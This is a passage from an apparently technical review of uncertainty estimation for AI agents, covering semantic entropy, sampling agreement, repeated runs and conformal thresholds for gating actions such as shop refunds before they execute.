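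If the grouping step wrongly splits answers that belong together, the entropy rises and causes a false alarm. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the model answered a question about the launch of a television service with either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The grouping step separated the two, which produced a false sign of confabulation. Wrongly merging different answers lowers the entropy and can hide an error, so it is the more dangerous mistake before an irreversible action. The blog post describes a case in which the grouping step treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to the question of what encephalitis inflames.

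Actions are harder to group by meaning because their effect may depend on a single character or on information outside the text. Suppose the refund tool accepts an item number instead of an amount, and the agent can query the shop's database for orders by delivery date.

| Two sampled actions | Same effect? | Same text? | Same parsed structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund(order='8841', amount=140)` and `refund(amount=140, order="8841")` | yes | no | yes |
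| `refund(order='8841', amount=140)` and `refund(order='8841', item=2)` | yes, if item 2 is the €140 pair | no | no |
| `WHERE delivered >= '2026-11-01'` and `WHERE delivered <= '2026-11-01'` | no, one finds recent orders and the other finds old ones | no | no |

Exact text matching splits many equivalent actions but almost never merges different ones, because two identical calls proposed from the same point will normally do the same thing. Comparing parsed calls fixes some of those splits, but not the one in the second row, which requires knowledge of the order. An entailment model might merge the two queries in the third row because they look so similar.

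Ye and colleagues tested these options on the same single-turn tool calls they used for token scores. For one model with 7 billion parameters, grouping samples by entailment gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for grouping by exact text. They argue that entailment is the wrong test because two calls are equivalent when they invoke the same functions with equivalent arguments. Across all eight models, matching parsed calls regardless of argument order raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.74 on the pooled answerable requests. The sum of token log-probabilities from one response scored higher, at 0.76. Samples of a tool call formed an average of 3.4 groups, compared with 6.4 for ordinary questions, so there was less disagreement to measure.

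Changing how samples are drawn can produce more disagreement. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 improved the AUROC by up to 0.04 on requests the tools could serve, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by up to 0.09. Drawing 30 samples instead of 10 added 0.01 to 0.03. With these changes, semantic entropy matched or slightly exceeded the plain token score on requests the tools could serve, but not on mixtures that included requests with no right call.

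### Grouping by what code does

Agents also act by writing code, and entailment fails more completely on code. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and the database language SQL. An entailment model put all the samples into one group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems. For those problems, semantic entropy was zero whether or not the code worked. Its AUROC was mostly between 0.47 and 0.58.

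Bouchard and colleagues replaced the entailment test with a language model that judged whether two programs produce the same output for every valid input. They call the resulting score functional entropy.

| Language | AUROC with entailment groups | AUROC with functional groups |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one model at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

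On Python, functional entropy also scored 0.06 to 0.09 higher than the best single-response measure, which was the highest token entropy in the program. Sampling therefore helped more with code than with tool calls, perhaps because a program leaves more room for different solutions. The margin was small on Java, where much of a program is standard text. The highest SQL result came from a model that solved only 21% of the problems. Bouchard and colleagues note that a developer with such a model should choose a better one before adding a filter.

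Running the programs showed that in more than 93% of the groups with several members, all the members produced the same results, so wrong merges were uncommon. This check is weaker for SQL because it only compared whether queries passed or failed, and two queries can fail for different reasons. Wrong splits were more frequent, affecting 10% to 18% of Python responses and at most 42% to 45% of SQL responses. They mostly cause a gate to stop some actions unnecessarily. Using a weaker model as the judge reduced the AUROC by up to 0.07.

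When the samples are programs, running them can replace the judge. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) groups programs that give identical outputs on a set of test inputs. This is an approximation because it misses differences that the inputs don't trigger, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which analyses a program with symbols in place of specific inputs, and abstains when the entropy over the groups exceeds a threshold. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups programs similarly, then trains small classifiers called probes to predict high entropy from the model's internal state.

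Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the groups are. An even split between refunds of €140 and €139 has the same entropy as an even split between €140 and €1,400. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) groups programs by their outputs and error types on shared inputs, then adds a measure of the distance between groups. For refunds, a developer could use the difference in euros, so the score would better reflect how much the shop could lose.

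### Grouping an agent's next action

The shop cannot issue ten refunds to see which are equivalent, but it could try them on a test copy of its systems or translate each proposal into a standard record of what would happen, such as the order, the item and the amount. The translation would handle the second row of the earlier table by looking up the price of item 2. Free text needs different treatment. *Tools in the Loop* (2025) leaves tool calls ungrouped because the tools in its experiments are simple to call, but it recommends taking entropy over groups of equivalent calls when the same call can be expressed in many ways, as with a question to another language model. The refund call with a written reason combines structured fields with free text. A gate could require an exact match on the order and the amount, and either ignore the wording of the reason or compare it by meaning.

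*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) applies this approach to agents that use tools through either structured calls or typed commands. It samples the agent repeatedly from the same state, decodes each output into an action, and computes the entropy over the decoded actions, so a typed command and a structured call can count as the same action. It separately reports outputs that can't be decoded, and gives an entropy only when at least two outputs can be. A gate would need a similar rule. If eight of ten proposals were malformed and the other two were both refunds of €140, the entropy would be zero even though most of the proposals were unusable.

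## Agreement between repeated actions and repeated runs

Once a developer can tell which sampled actions match, the simplest measure of uncertainty is the share that match the most common one. This measure comes from self-consistency, a voting method that Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They had models reason through each question 40 times and chose the most common answer, expecting correct reasoning to reach the same answer and mistaken reasoning to reach different ones. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

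Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher on questions where more of the samples backed the winning answer, and suggested using that share as an estimate of uncertainty. This is the agreement score. For $k$ samples $a_1$ to $a_k$,

$$s = \max_a \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the earlier split of six, three and one, the score is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if the four minority samples all proposed different things, although the semantic entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23 nats. A vote would issue the €140 refund in both cases. A gate with a cut-off of 0.8 would stop it.

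### Repeating a step or repeating a run

An agent takes many steps, so a developer has to decide what to repeat. One option is to hold the transcript fixed and sample the next action several times without executing any of the samples. The other is to restart the task several times and let each run finish, with its tools working as usual.

*Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) points out that drawing $k$ samples at each of $T$ steps takes $kT$ model calls. Repeating a $T$-step run $k$ times takes about the same number, but the two options differ in other ways, including how many tool calls they make. Suppose a refund case takes eight steps, each with a tool call, and the developer wants ten samples. Either option takes about 80 model calls. Sampling ten actions at each step and executing one of them takes eight tool calls, while ten full runs take about 80.

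| | Resample the next action | Repeat the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls, checking every step | 80 | 80 |
| Model calls, checking only the refund | 17 | 80 |
| Tool calls executed | 8 | 80 |
| Needs systems that can be reset | no | yes, if any tool changes something |
| Score available | before the action | after the runs finish |

Resampling the next action is the natural choice for a gate because it gives a score before the agent acts. But all the samples share the same history, so if the agent looked up the wrong order at step two, all ten may propose refunding that order. A fresh run might look up the right one and expose the mistake. For ten fresh runs, however, the shop would need a test copy of its systems and a simulated customer. Repeating runs is much easier when the tools only read information.

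### Voting on every action

In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether resampling improves an agent that operates websites. At each step they sampled up to 20 actions, used a language model to merge equivalent ones, and executed the most common. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, success rose from 38.8% with one sample to 43.2% with ten, and was 43.0% with 20. Taking 20 samples used about 19 times as many tokens as taking one. On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks on real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with 20. Lee and colleagues think that similar actions with different wording may have split the vote. In Sethi's experiment, which ran one small model on 30 simulated household tasks, success was 36.7% whether the agent took one, four or eight samples per step.

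Disagreement was more useful as a warning. In the web tasks, votes were more spread out in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded, and the difference grew at later steps. Lee and colleagues also tried an arbiter, an extra model call that chooses among the sampled actions. It helped on average but sometimes overrode a correct consensus. Calling it only when the votes were divided improved on plain voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than sampling heavily at every step. A gate could likewise send only contested actions for an outside check.

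Sampling can also stop early when the first few actions agree. Sethi sampled two actions, accepted the result if they matched, and otherwise kept sampling until 75% agreed or the total reached eight. This cut the number of calls per task from 47 to 16 compared with always sampling eight, with no change in success. Stopping early is riskier when agreement is used to gate actions. If the right refund is €60 but the agent proposes €140 with a probability of 0.7, the first two samples will both be €140 about half the time, and the gate will let the wrong refund through.

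A small experiment in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of repetition. It used 50 recorded runs by GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. At each of 647 decision points, Bouchard and Chauhan sampled the next action five more times and checked whether its name matched the recorded one. Average or minimum agreement over a run predicted the run's outcome with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.59. The best measure based on repeating the whole task three times had an AUROC of 0.65. Only 12 of the 50 runs had succeeded, and the 95% interval for the 0.65 is 0.46 to 0.81, so the difference could be due to chance. The action comparison also ignored arguments, so refunds of €60 and €140 would have counted as agreement.

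All three resampling studies related agreement to the outcome of the whole run. None of them labeled individual actions, so they could not test whether disagreement about an action predicts that the action is wrong, which is more directly relevant to a gate.

### Ten runs of 200 questions

The evidence on whole runs is more extensive. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents 200 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for document titles, retrieve a document, or finish with an answer. None of these tools changes anything, so the runs could be repeated safely. Four models each attempted every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs.

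Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions in ten runs, and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Measures of agreement detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. These AUROCs are probably a little optimistic, because Mehta reports the best measure for each model on the same questions used to compare the measures.

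The table compares three ways of using the runs. The last column multiplies the error rate among the passed answers by the coverage.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage | Wrong answers passed, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 6.6% |
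| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 17.2% |

For three of the models, acting only on unanimous answers reduced the error rate by a third to a half. It hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro, even though that model had the highest AUROC, 0.78. The AUROC was based on the number of different action sequences, while the filter compared final answers, and Gemini apparently often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. On the 61% of questions where Gemini used at most two sequences, its accuracy was 86.5%. A filter on its actions would therefore have worked about as well as the answer filter did for the other models, but it would have needed ten runs instead of three.

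The count of repeated errors depends on whether actions or answers are compared. Mehta calls a task consistently wrong if the model used at most two action sequences and its majority answer was wrong. Such tasks made up 5.5% of the total for Llama, 9% for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 10% for Claude. They accounted for 61% of Claude's wrong majority answers but 25% of Llama's. Mehta treats these tasks as the limit on what filtering can achieve. But for Gemini, three runs agreed on a wrong answer on 17% of the questions, nearly twice its share of consistently wrong tasks. A gate that compares outcomes will therefore miss errors that agents reach by different routes. Comparing actions instead will stop many correct runs because they took different routes. For Llama, the majority answer was correct on 38% of all questions despite four or more action sequences.

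The sampling settings can also create false agreement. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs. The service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. Under the original settings, a gate would have scored almost every case as certain. Mehta also reports a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-5, but *AgentAbstain* states that users cannot set the temperature of GPT-5 models. A developer should therefore check that the samples can differ before relying on their agreement.

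### Why filtering worked better than voting

Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Voting over ten raised it by 4.4 points for Llama and slightly lowered it for Gemini. To see how voting can fail while filtering works, suppose the shop's agent handles 100 cases. It is always right in 60 and always makes the same mistake in 10. In the other 30, it proposes the right refund half the time and one particular wrong refund the other half.

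A majority vote over three runs gets 75 cases right on average, the same as a single run, because in the mixed cases the majority is as likely to be wrong as right. Requiring all three runs to agree passes the first 60 cases, the ten repeated errors and about a quarter of the mixed cases, and 82% of the passed cases are right. If more runs have to agree, fewer mixed cases pass and accuracy approaches 60 out of 70, or 86%, but the ten repeated errors always pass.

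When runs differ, voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Mehta argues that this happens less often with agents than with single answers, because an early wrong search commits the agent to a wrong path. That explains why one run fails to recover, but not why other runs would go wrong in the same way, which they must for the vote to fail. The contrast with Wang and colleagues' results is also less informative than it appears, because they used much weaker models on different tasks and drew 40 samples.

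The scoring also favors filtering, because a filter can leave difficult questions out. With Claude, voting gave the right answer to 82% of all questions, while the unanimous filter passed a right answer on only 54% and left 38% unanswered. The better method depends on how much a wrong refund costs compared with a staff check.

### Hard questions and wrongly marked answers

Agreement might predict accuracy only because agents agree on easy questions. Mehta checked this by sorting the questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. Among the easy ones, accuracy was higher on consistent tasks than on inconsistent ones by 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, but Claude showed no such gap. After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, the association remained significant for every model except Claude, which was right so often that its accuracy varied little.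 Difficulty therefore accounts for much of the effect. A gate can still benefit from detecting difficult cases, though a signal that takes less compute might detect them equally well.

On hard questions the pattern reversed for three of the four models, which were less accurate on the tasks where they behaved consistently. Across all pairings of a model with a hard question, 61 showed consistent behaviour, and automatic marking counted 52 of those as wrong. One annotator reviewed the 52 wrong answers and judged about 30% to be correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference had "Pasek & Paul". The other 70%, about 36 cases, were real errors that the model made consistently. Under a more lenient marking rule, the reversal disappeared.

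Mehta extended the study to SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software by typing commands. The same four models each attempted 50 tasks five times. The models ranked in the same order as on HotpotQA, with run length varying least for Claude and most for Llama. This suggests that steadiness is partly a property of the model. Mehta gives success rates for only ten of the tasks, and none for Gemini, so the results don't show that agreement predicts correct fixes.

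### Tools in the same order, with different arguments

HotpotQA agents only read documents, but Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models simulated tools that could also send email and create calendar events. Each model attempted 19 tasks ten times, or 1,140 runs in all. Across repeated runs, the sequences of tool names were 87% similar on average, but the arguments were only 69% similar. When the tool sequences agreed closely, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they did not. Agreement on arguments was not significantly related to success.

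Comparing only the sequence of tool calls would not be enough for the refund, because ten runs might all look up the order, read the policy and call the refund tool, but with different amounts. In Yagubyan's tasks, many differences between arguments were harmless, such as the wording of a search or the body of an email.

Comparing arguments also requires matching the right steps. Yagubyan matched calls by position, comparing the arguments of the first call in one run with those of the first call in another, and so on. If the agent reads the policy before looking up the order in one run and does the reverse in another, this method counts a disagreement at both steps, even though the agent has the same information afterwards in both runs.

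### GraphACM

In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solve this problem by comparing actions taken in the same situation, whenever it arises. They run a task ten times and describe the state before each action by the current environment and what the agent has already learnt or done. They then merge equal states from different runs to form a graph in which each point is a state and each arrow is an action.

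Let $n_v$ be the number of runs that act from state $v$. The local score $S_v$ is the share of pairs among those runs that took the same action, with the same arguments. A state that only one run visited gets a score of zero. The overall score weights each state by the number of runs that visited it and divides by the total number of actions:

$$S_G = \frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i},$$

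where $T_i$ is the number of actions in run $i$.

Suppose the agent looks up the order first in five runs of the refund case and reads the policy first in the other five. It then takes the remaining step in each run, so by that point it knows both the order and the policy in all ten. It next proposes refunding €140 in seven runs and €60 in three.

| State | Runs | Next actions | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|
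| Start | 10 | 5 look up the order, 5 read the policy | 0.44 |
| Order known | 5 | all read the policy | 1 |
| Policy known | 5 | all look up the order | 1 |
| Both known | 10 | 7 refund €140, 3 refund €60 | 0.53 |

The overall score is 0.66. If all ten runs had proposed €140, it would have been 0.81, because harmless differences in where the runs begin would still lower it. The disagreement about money lowers the overall score by only 0.15, but it lowers the local score at the refund from 1 to 0.53, so the local score looks more suitable for a gate. Ma and colleagues use local scores to show where runs diverge, but test only the overall score as a predictor.

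They tested it with GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B on three sets of tasks. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, AppWorld has simulated phone and web apps that the agent operates through code, and WebShop has shopping instructions. A task counted as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded.

| Measure | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
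| GraphACM | 0.91–0.96 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.64–0.72 | 0.811 |
| Agreement on arguments, step by step | 0.73–0.78 | 0.70–0.89 | 0.61–0.68 | 0.729 |
| Similarity of tool sequences | 0.52–0.78 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.674 |
| Number of distinct action sequences | 0.66–0.87 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.632 |

GraphACM was clearly better than the other agreement measures on average. Stated confidence came second at 0.769, although in Mehta's study it was close to guessing. Counting distinct sequences, which had worked for Mehta, was no better than guessing on AppWorld. Runs there averaged 16 to 28 steps, and over that many steps even successful runs are unlikely to match exactly. Agreement on arguments predicted success better than agreement on tool sequences, the reverse of Yagubyan's result. When Ma and colleagues ignored arguments in their own measure, the average fell from 0.811 to 0.794. The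 loss was largest on ALFWorld, where the action was often "go to" and the decision was where to go. On AppWorld, where the tools have more specific names, ignoring arguments helped slightly.

The score's success on ALFWorld may come partly from run length. Failed tasks took 46 to 48 steps on average, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones took 15 to 23. The formula counts each run at most once per state but divides by all of its steps, so an agent that keeps returning to the same states lowers the score even when its runs agree. Ma and colleagues did not compare the score with a plain step count.

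The weakest results came from WebShop, the set closest to the shop's own work. Shopping runs tend to follow the same pattern of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying. Some tasks that failed in all ten runs still had high agreement. Ma and colleagues warn that consistency "should not be used alone to authorize consequential agent actions".

### Tasks that change a database

In the τ²-bench tasks, agents change flight bookings, retail orders and phone accounts in a database. Bouchard and Chauhan ran five models on these tasks, once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7. They used a separate language model to judge whether each repeated run reached the same outcome as the original. This measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, but only 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks. GPT-4o mini succeeded on 11% of those telecom tasks, so most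 comparisons were between two failures.

Across the three domains, the judging model found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs had succeeded, 22% of pairs where only one had, and 40% of pairs where both had failed. Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judging model against the database and found it accurate, but they had to leave out pairs in which neither run reached the correct state, so the 40% figure is the least certain.

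On airline tasks, simply counting the turns or tool calls in the original run predicted failure better than the best agreement measure for three of the five models. For MiniMax-M3, the most recent large model in the test, the number of turns had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for agreement, and needed no repeated runs. These differences are uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan computed every score from finished runs, and a turn count is complete only when the run ends. They did not test whether a gate using these scores would have prevented a harmful change, and they caution that an unvalidated score could give false assurance.

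The decision to act at all can also vary between runs. *AgentAbstain* ran its tasks three times with two newer models. Among tasks where the agent should have held back, GPT-5.5 did so in some runs but not others on 16.2%, and Kimi K2.5 on 37.3%, even though Kimi ran at temperature zero. Repeated runs could expose those errors. But GPT-5.5 more often failed to hold back in all three runs, and a gate that compared only whether the agent acted would miss every one of those consistent failures.

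## Setting the threshold, and what happens when the tasks change

The best cut-off for an agreement score or an entropy depends on what mistakes and checks cost. Suppose a wrong action costs $L$, a staff check costs $c$, and the check always catches the mistake. If the action has a probability $p$ of being wrong, letting it through costs $pL$ on average, while checking it costs $c$ either way. The gate should let the action through when

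$$pL < c, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p < \frac{c}{L}.$$

With the €3 check from the earlier example, the limit is 15% for a €20 refund that the shop cannot recover and 2.1% for a €140 refund. If the shop owes the customer €60 but sends €140, it loses only €80, and the limit is 3.8%. If staff catch only a share $r$ of wrong refunds, a check is worth less and the limit rises to $c/(rL)$. When nobody is available to check, the agent must either act or stop. If a right action brings a benefit $B$, acting is better than stopping when $(1-p)B > pL$, so the limit is $B/(B+L)$.

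The rule requires a probability of error, which neither entropy nor agreement gives. Refunds that nine samples in ten propose may be wrong much more or less than 10% of the time, so the developer has to estimate the error rate at each score from past cases.

### What a gate catches when errors are rare

How useful a gate is depends heavily on the share of the agent's actions that are wrong. Suppose a gate stops 60% of wrong actions and 15% of right ones. A signal with only two values, high and low, would need an AUROC of 0.725 to do this, which is similar to many results for tool calls and repeated runs. The table shows what happens to 1,000 actions when 5% of them are wrong and when 0.5% are.

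| | 5% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong actions stopped | 30 | 3 |
| Right actions stopped | about 143 | about 149 |
| Errors as a share of all stops | 17% | 2% |
| Error rate among the actions that pass | 2.4% | 0.24% |

In the first case, staff check about 173 actions for around €520 and prevent 30 errors, which is €17 per error prevented. Checking the other 828 actions as well would prevent the remaining 20 errors at about €124 each. The gate is worth having if an average error costs between €17 and €124. The shop should check nothing if errors cost less than that and everything if they cost more.

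In the second case, each prevented error costs about €152, although the signal distinguishes correct actions from errors just as well. Staff would find one error in every 51 stops and may start to approve refunds without looking closely. When an agent makes fewer errors, the signal must therefore be more accurate to justify the same gate.

### What ten agreeing samples establish

A developer might respond by passing only unanimous actions. If the agent has a probability $q$ of proposing something different each time, $n$ independent samples all agree with a probability of $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest $q$ that $n$ agreeing samples leave plausible at 95% confidence:

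$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten agreeing samples give a bound of 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 agreeing samples, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Under the cost rule, 0.1% is the limit for an action that could lose the shop €3,000.

Even 3,000 agreeing samples would bound only the rate of disagreement. The agent that counts the return window from the delivery date would approve the same late refund every time. To bound the error rate, the shop has to count cases that someone has checked. If staff check 59 randomly chosen past refunds on which all samples agreed and find every one correct, the error rate for such refunds is below 5% at 95% confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for samples, but each checked refund takes staff time.

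### Choosing a cut-off from past cases

A risk–coverage curve shows the coverage and the error rate among the passed cases at each possible cut-off. The developer calculates both from past cases that have been checked, sorted from most to least certain. The table gives five points on the curve for 500 invented refunds, each sampled ten times.

| Samples that must agree | Coverage | Wrong among those passed | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Error rate at exactly this level of agreement |
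|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4 of 200 (2.0%) | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 9 or more | 60% | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 or more | 72% | 22 of 360 (6.1%) | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| 7 or more | 82% | 37 of 410 (9.0%) | 11.7% | 30.0% |
| Any number | 100% | 75 of 500 (15.0%) | 17.9% | 42.2% (6 or fewer) |

The upper bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors 5% of the time. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the most permissive cut-off whose upper bound stays within the target. For a target of 10%, this requires eight samples to agree. Requiring only seven gives an observed error rate of 9.0%, but the upper bound is 11.7%, which exceeds the target.

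Trying many cut-offs on the same cases makes it more likely that one meets the error target by luck. To avoid this, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use half of the checked cases to propose cut-offs and the other half to test them, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. This procedure, called Learn-then-Test, guarantees that the error rate among passed cases stays within the target, except for a chosen probability that the checked cases were misleading.

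A threshold can keep the promised average error rate over the passed cases and still pass individual cases that break the cost rule. In the table, requiring at least eight samples to agree meets the 10% target, but refunds on which exactly eight agree are wrong 16.7% of the time. That is above the 15% limit for a €20 refund, so the shop should send even €20 refunds to staff when only eight samples agree. For €140 refunds, even unanimous agreement is barely enough, since the observed error rate of 2.0% is just under the 2.1% limit and the true rate could be twice as high. A stricter agreement threshold cannot remove the four errors on which all the samples agreed.

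### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses past cases to build a set of plausible actions for each new case. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) uses the common "split" version, which the shop could apply as follows.

1. Collect $n$ past cases in which staff recorded the right action.
2. Score how poorly each right action fits the agent's samples, for example as one minus the share of samples that proposed it.
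3. Choose a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$ and let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the scores.
4. For a new case, put every action with a score of at most $\hat q$ into the set. Carry out the action if the set contains exactly one, and otherwise ask or stop.

With 99 past cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.6. An action then enters the set if it appears in at least 40% of the samples. If seven samples are for €140 and three are for €60, the set contains only €140, and the gate allows that refund. An even split puts both amounts in the set, so the agent asks the customer. If the samples are spread evenly over five different actions, the set is empty.

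The method works because, if the new case is like the other 99, the score of its right action is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. The right action is left out of the set only if its score is among the ten highest, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

The guarantee is that the set will miss the right action in at most 10% of all cases. It does not limit the error rate among the actions the gate passes. Suppose half the sets contain a single action, which the gate passes, and the misses, 10% of all cases, all fall in that half. Then one in five of the passed actions is wrong. A developer who wants to control the error rate among passed actions should certify a cut-off directly.

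Another version controls false alarms. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, calibrate on prompts that the model answered correctly. For a new case with an uncertainty score $t$, they calculate

$$\text{conformal } p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \geq t}{1 + n}.$$

If four of 99 correct refunds had entropy at least as high as the new refund, the value is 0.05. A gate that stops every refund with a value of 0.05 or less will stop at most about 5% of correct refunds. In the example of 1,000 actions, this method would control the share of right actions that the gate stopped, which was 15%. It doesn't guarantee that the gate will catch any particular share of wrong actions.

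### When past and future cases differ

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines past and future scores as exchangeable if shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution. Refunds drawn at random from the same month meet this condition, but refunds from November and January may not if January brings more returned gifts.

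The assumption can fail for agents even when customers don't change. Lin and colleagues point out that each step depends on the agent's earlier outputs, so errors within a run are correlated. A developer therefore can't count 20 steps from one run as 20 separate calibration cases. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that updating a safety margin can also change a system's behaviour, and with it the distribution of future scores. If staff review only the refunds the gate stops, the shop never learns how many of the others were wrong, so it needs to check a random sample of those too.

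A change in the cases or the model can damage a gate's calibration or its ranking. If a model update halves every entropy but keeps the refunds in the same order, the old cut-off lets too many through, and newly checked cases are enough to set a new one. If the update instead gives wrong refunds the same spread of entropies as correct ones, entropy can no longer rank them, and newly checked cases can reveal the failure but not fix it.

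### Cut-offs that no longer fit

A cut-off can fail even when only the mix of cases changes. Salem and colleagues tested three small models on school science questions and set one cut-off for each model, with a target error rate of 10%. The calibration questions were one-third easy, one-third medium and one-third hard. When hard questions made up half of the test set, the error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. With a separate cut-off for each level of difficulty, it exceeded the target in no trials for Qwen and Llama and in 11% for Gemma.

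That comparison was partly circular, because Salem and colleagues had sorted questions into difficulty levels by the same score that the gate used. When they sorted by another model's score, the single cut-off failed in 31% to 39% of trials and separate cut-offs failed in 2% to 7%. Setting cut-offs by difficulty would require knowing the difficulty before the agent acts. The type of action is always known by then, so a shop could at least set separate cut-offs for refunds and address changes.

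Changing the prompt to ask for explicit reasoning did more damage. With the original prompt, Qwen's cut-off passed 87% of questions with an error rate of 7%. With the new prompt, the same cut-off passed 67% with an error rate of 20%. Recalibration brought the error rate back to 7%, but coverage fell to 36%. Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to higher entropy in answers with reasoning. That would explain why fewer questions passed, but not why the answers that passed were wrong so much more often. Some confident answers must also have become less reliable, and recalibration could compensate only by stopping many more questions. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference.

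A shift in the data can also make a gate block nearly everything. Li tested conformal sets on six language models that classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack, using two datasets. When Li moved a model and its calibration from one dataset to the other, the right label was missing from the set in 100% of cases, even where the model's top choice was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty. A gate that acts only on single-label sets would therefore have blocked almost all traffic decisions, including many correct ones. Operators can easily notice this failure by counting empty sets, which doesn't require knowing the right labels.

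The test by Saeed and colleagues is closer to the situation of an agent whose tools or requests change. They had three small models choose from lists of options, then changed the subject, how often each answer was right, or the list itself. Some lists were reordered or reworded, some gained a near-duplicate option, and some had no option that fitted the request. The target was again an error rate of 10%. A method that learned to combine several uncertainty signals missed the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. The probability of the top option, certified in the same way, missed it in 5 to 15, and conformal sets missed it in 9 to 14.

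Saeed and colleagues calibrated all three methods on the familiar tasks and two additional datasets, so the learned score held up fairly well under several kinds of change. But they state that no guarantee is possible for changes the calibration data does not cover.

### Rankings that do not transfer

Early evidence on ranking came from probes trained on a model's internal state. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds, one trained to predict whether semantic entropy would be high and the other to predict whether the answer would be right. Once trained, both need only a single response. The comparison used four question-answering datasets, with Llama 2 and other models of that period.

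On familiar datasets, the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. On datasets they had not been trained on, the semantic entropy probes did better by 2 to 11 AUROC points, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on accuracy may learn which subjects in the training data the model tends to get wrong, which helps little on other data. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the way its internal state encodes it may be more stable. Sampling ten answers and calculating semantic entropy directly still worked better than either probe, and it doesn't depend on training that might fail to transfer.

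The newest study of agents tested transfer on a much larger scale. Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, used five open models in 15 environments, including software repair, web browsing and customer service. Their method starts from the agent's usual success rate and updates it with each piece of evidence $e_j$, such as a failed tool call or an uncertain response:

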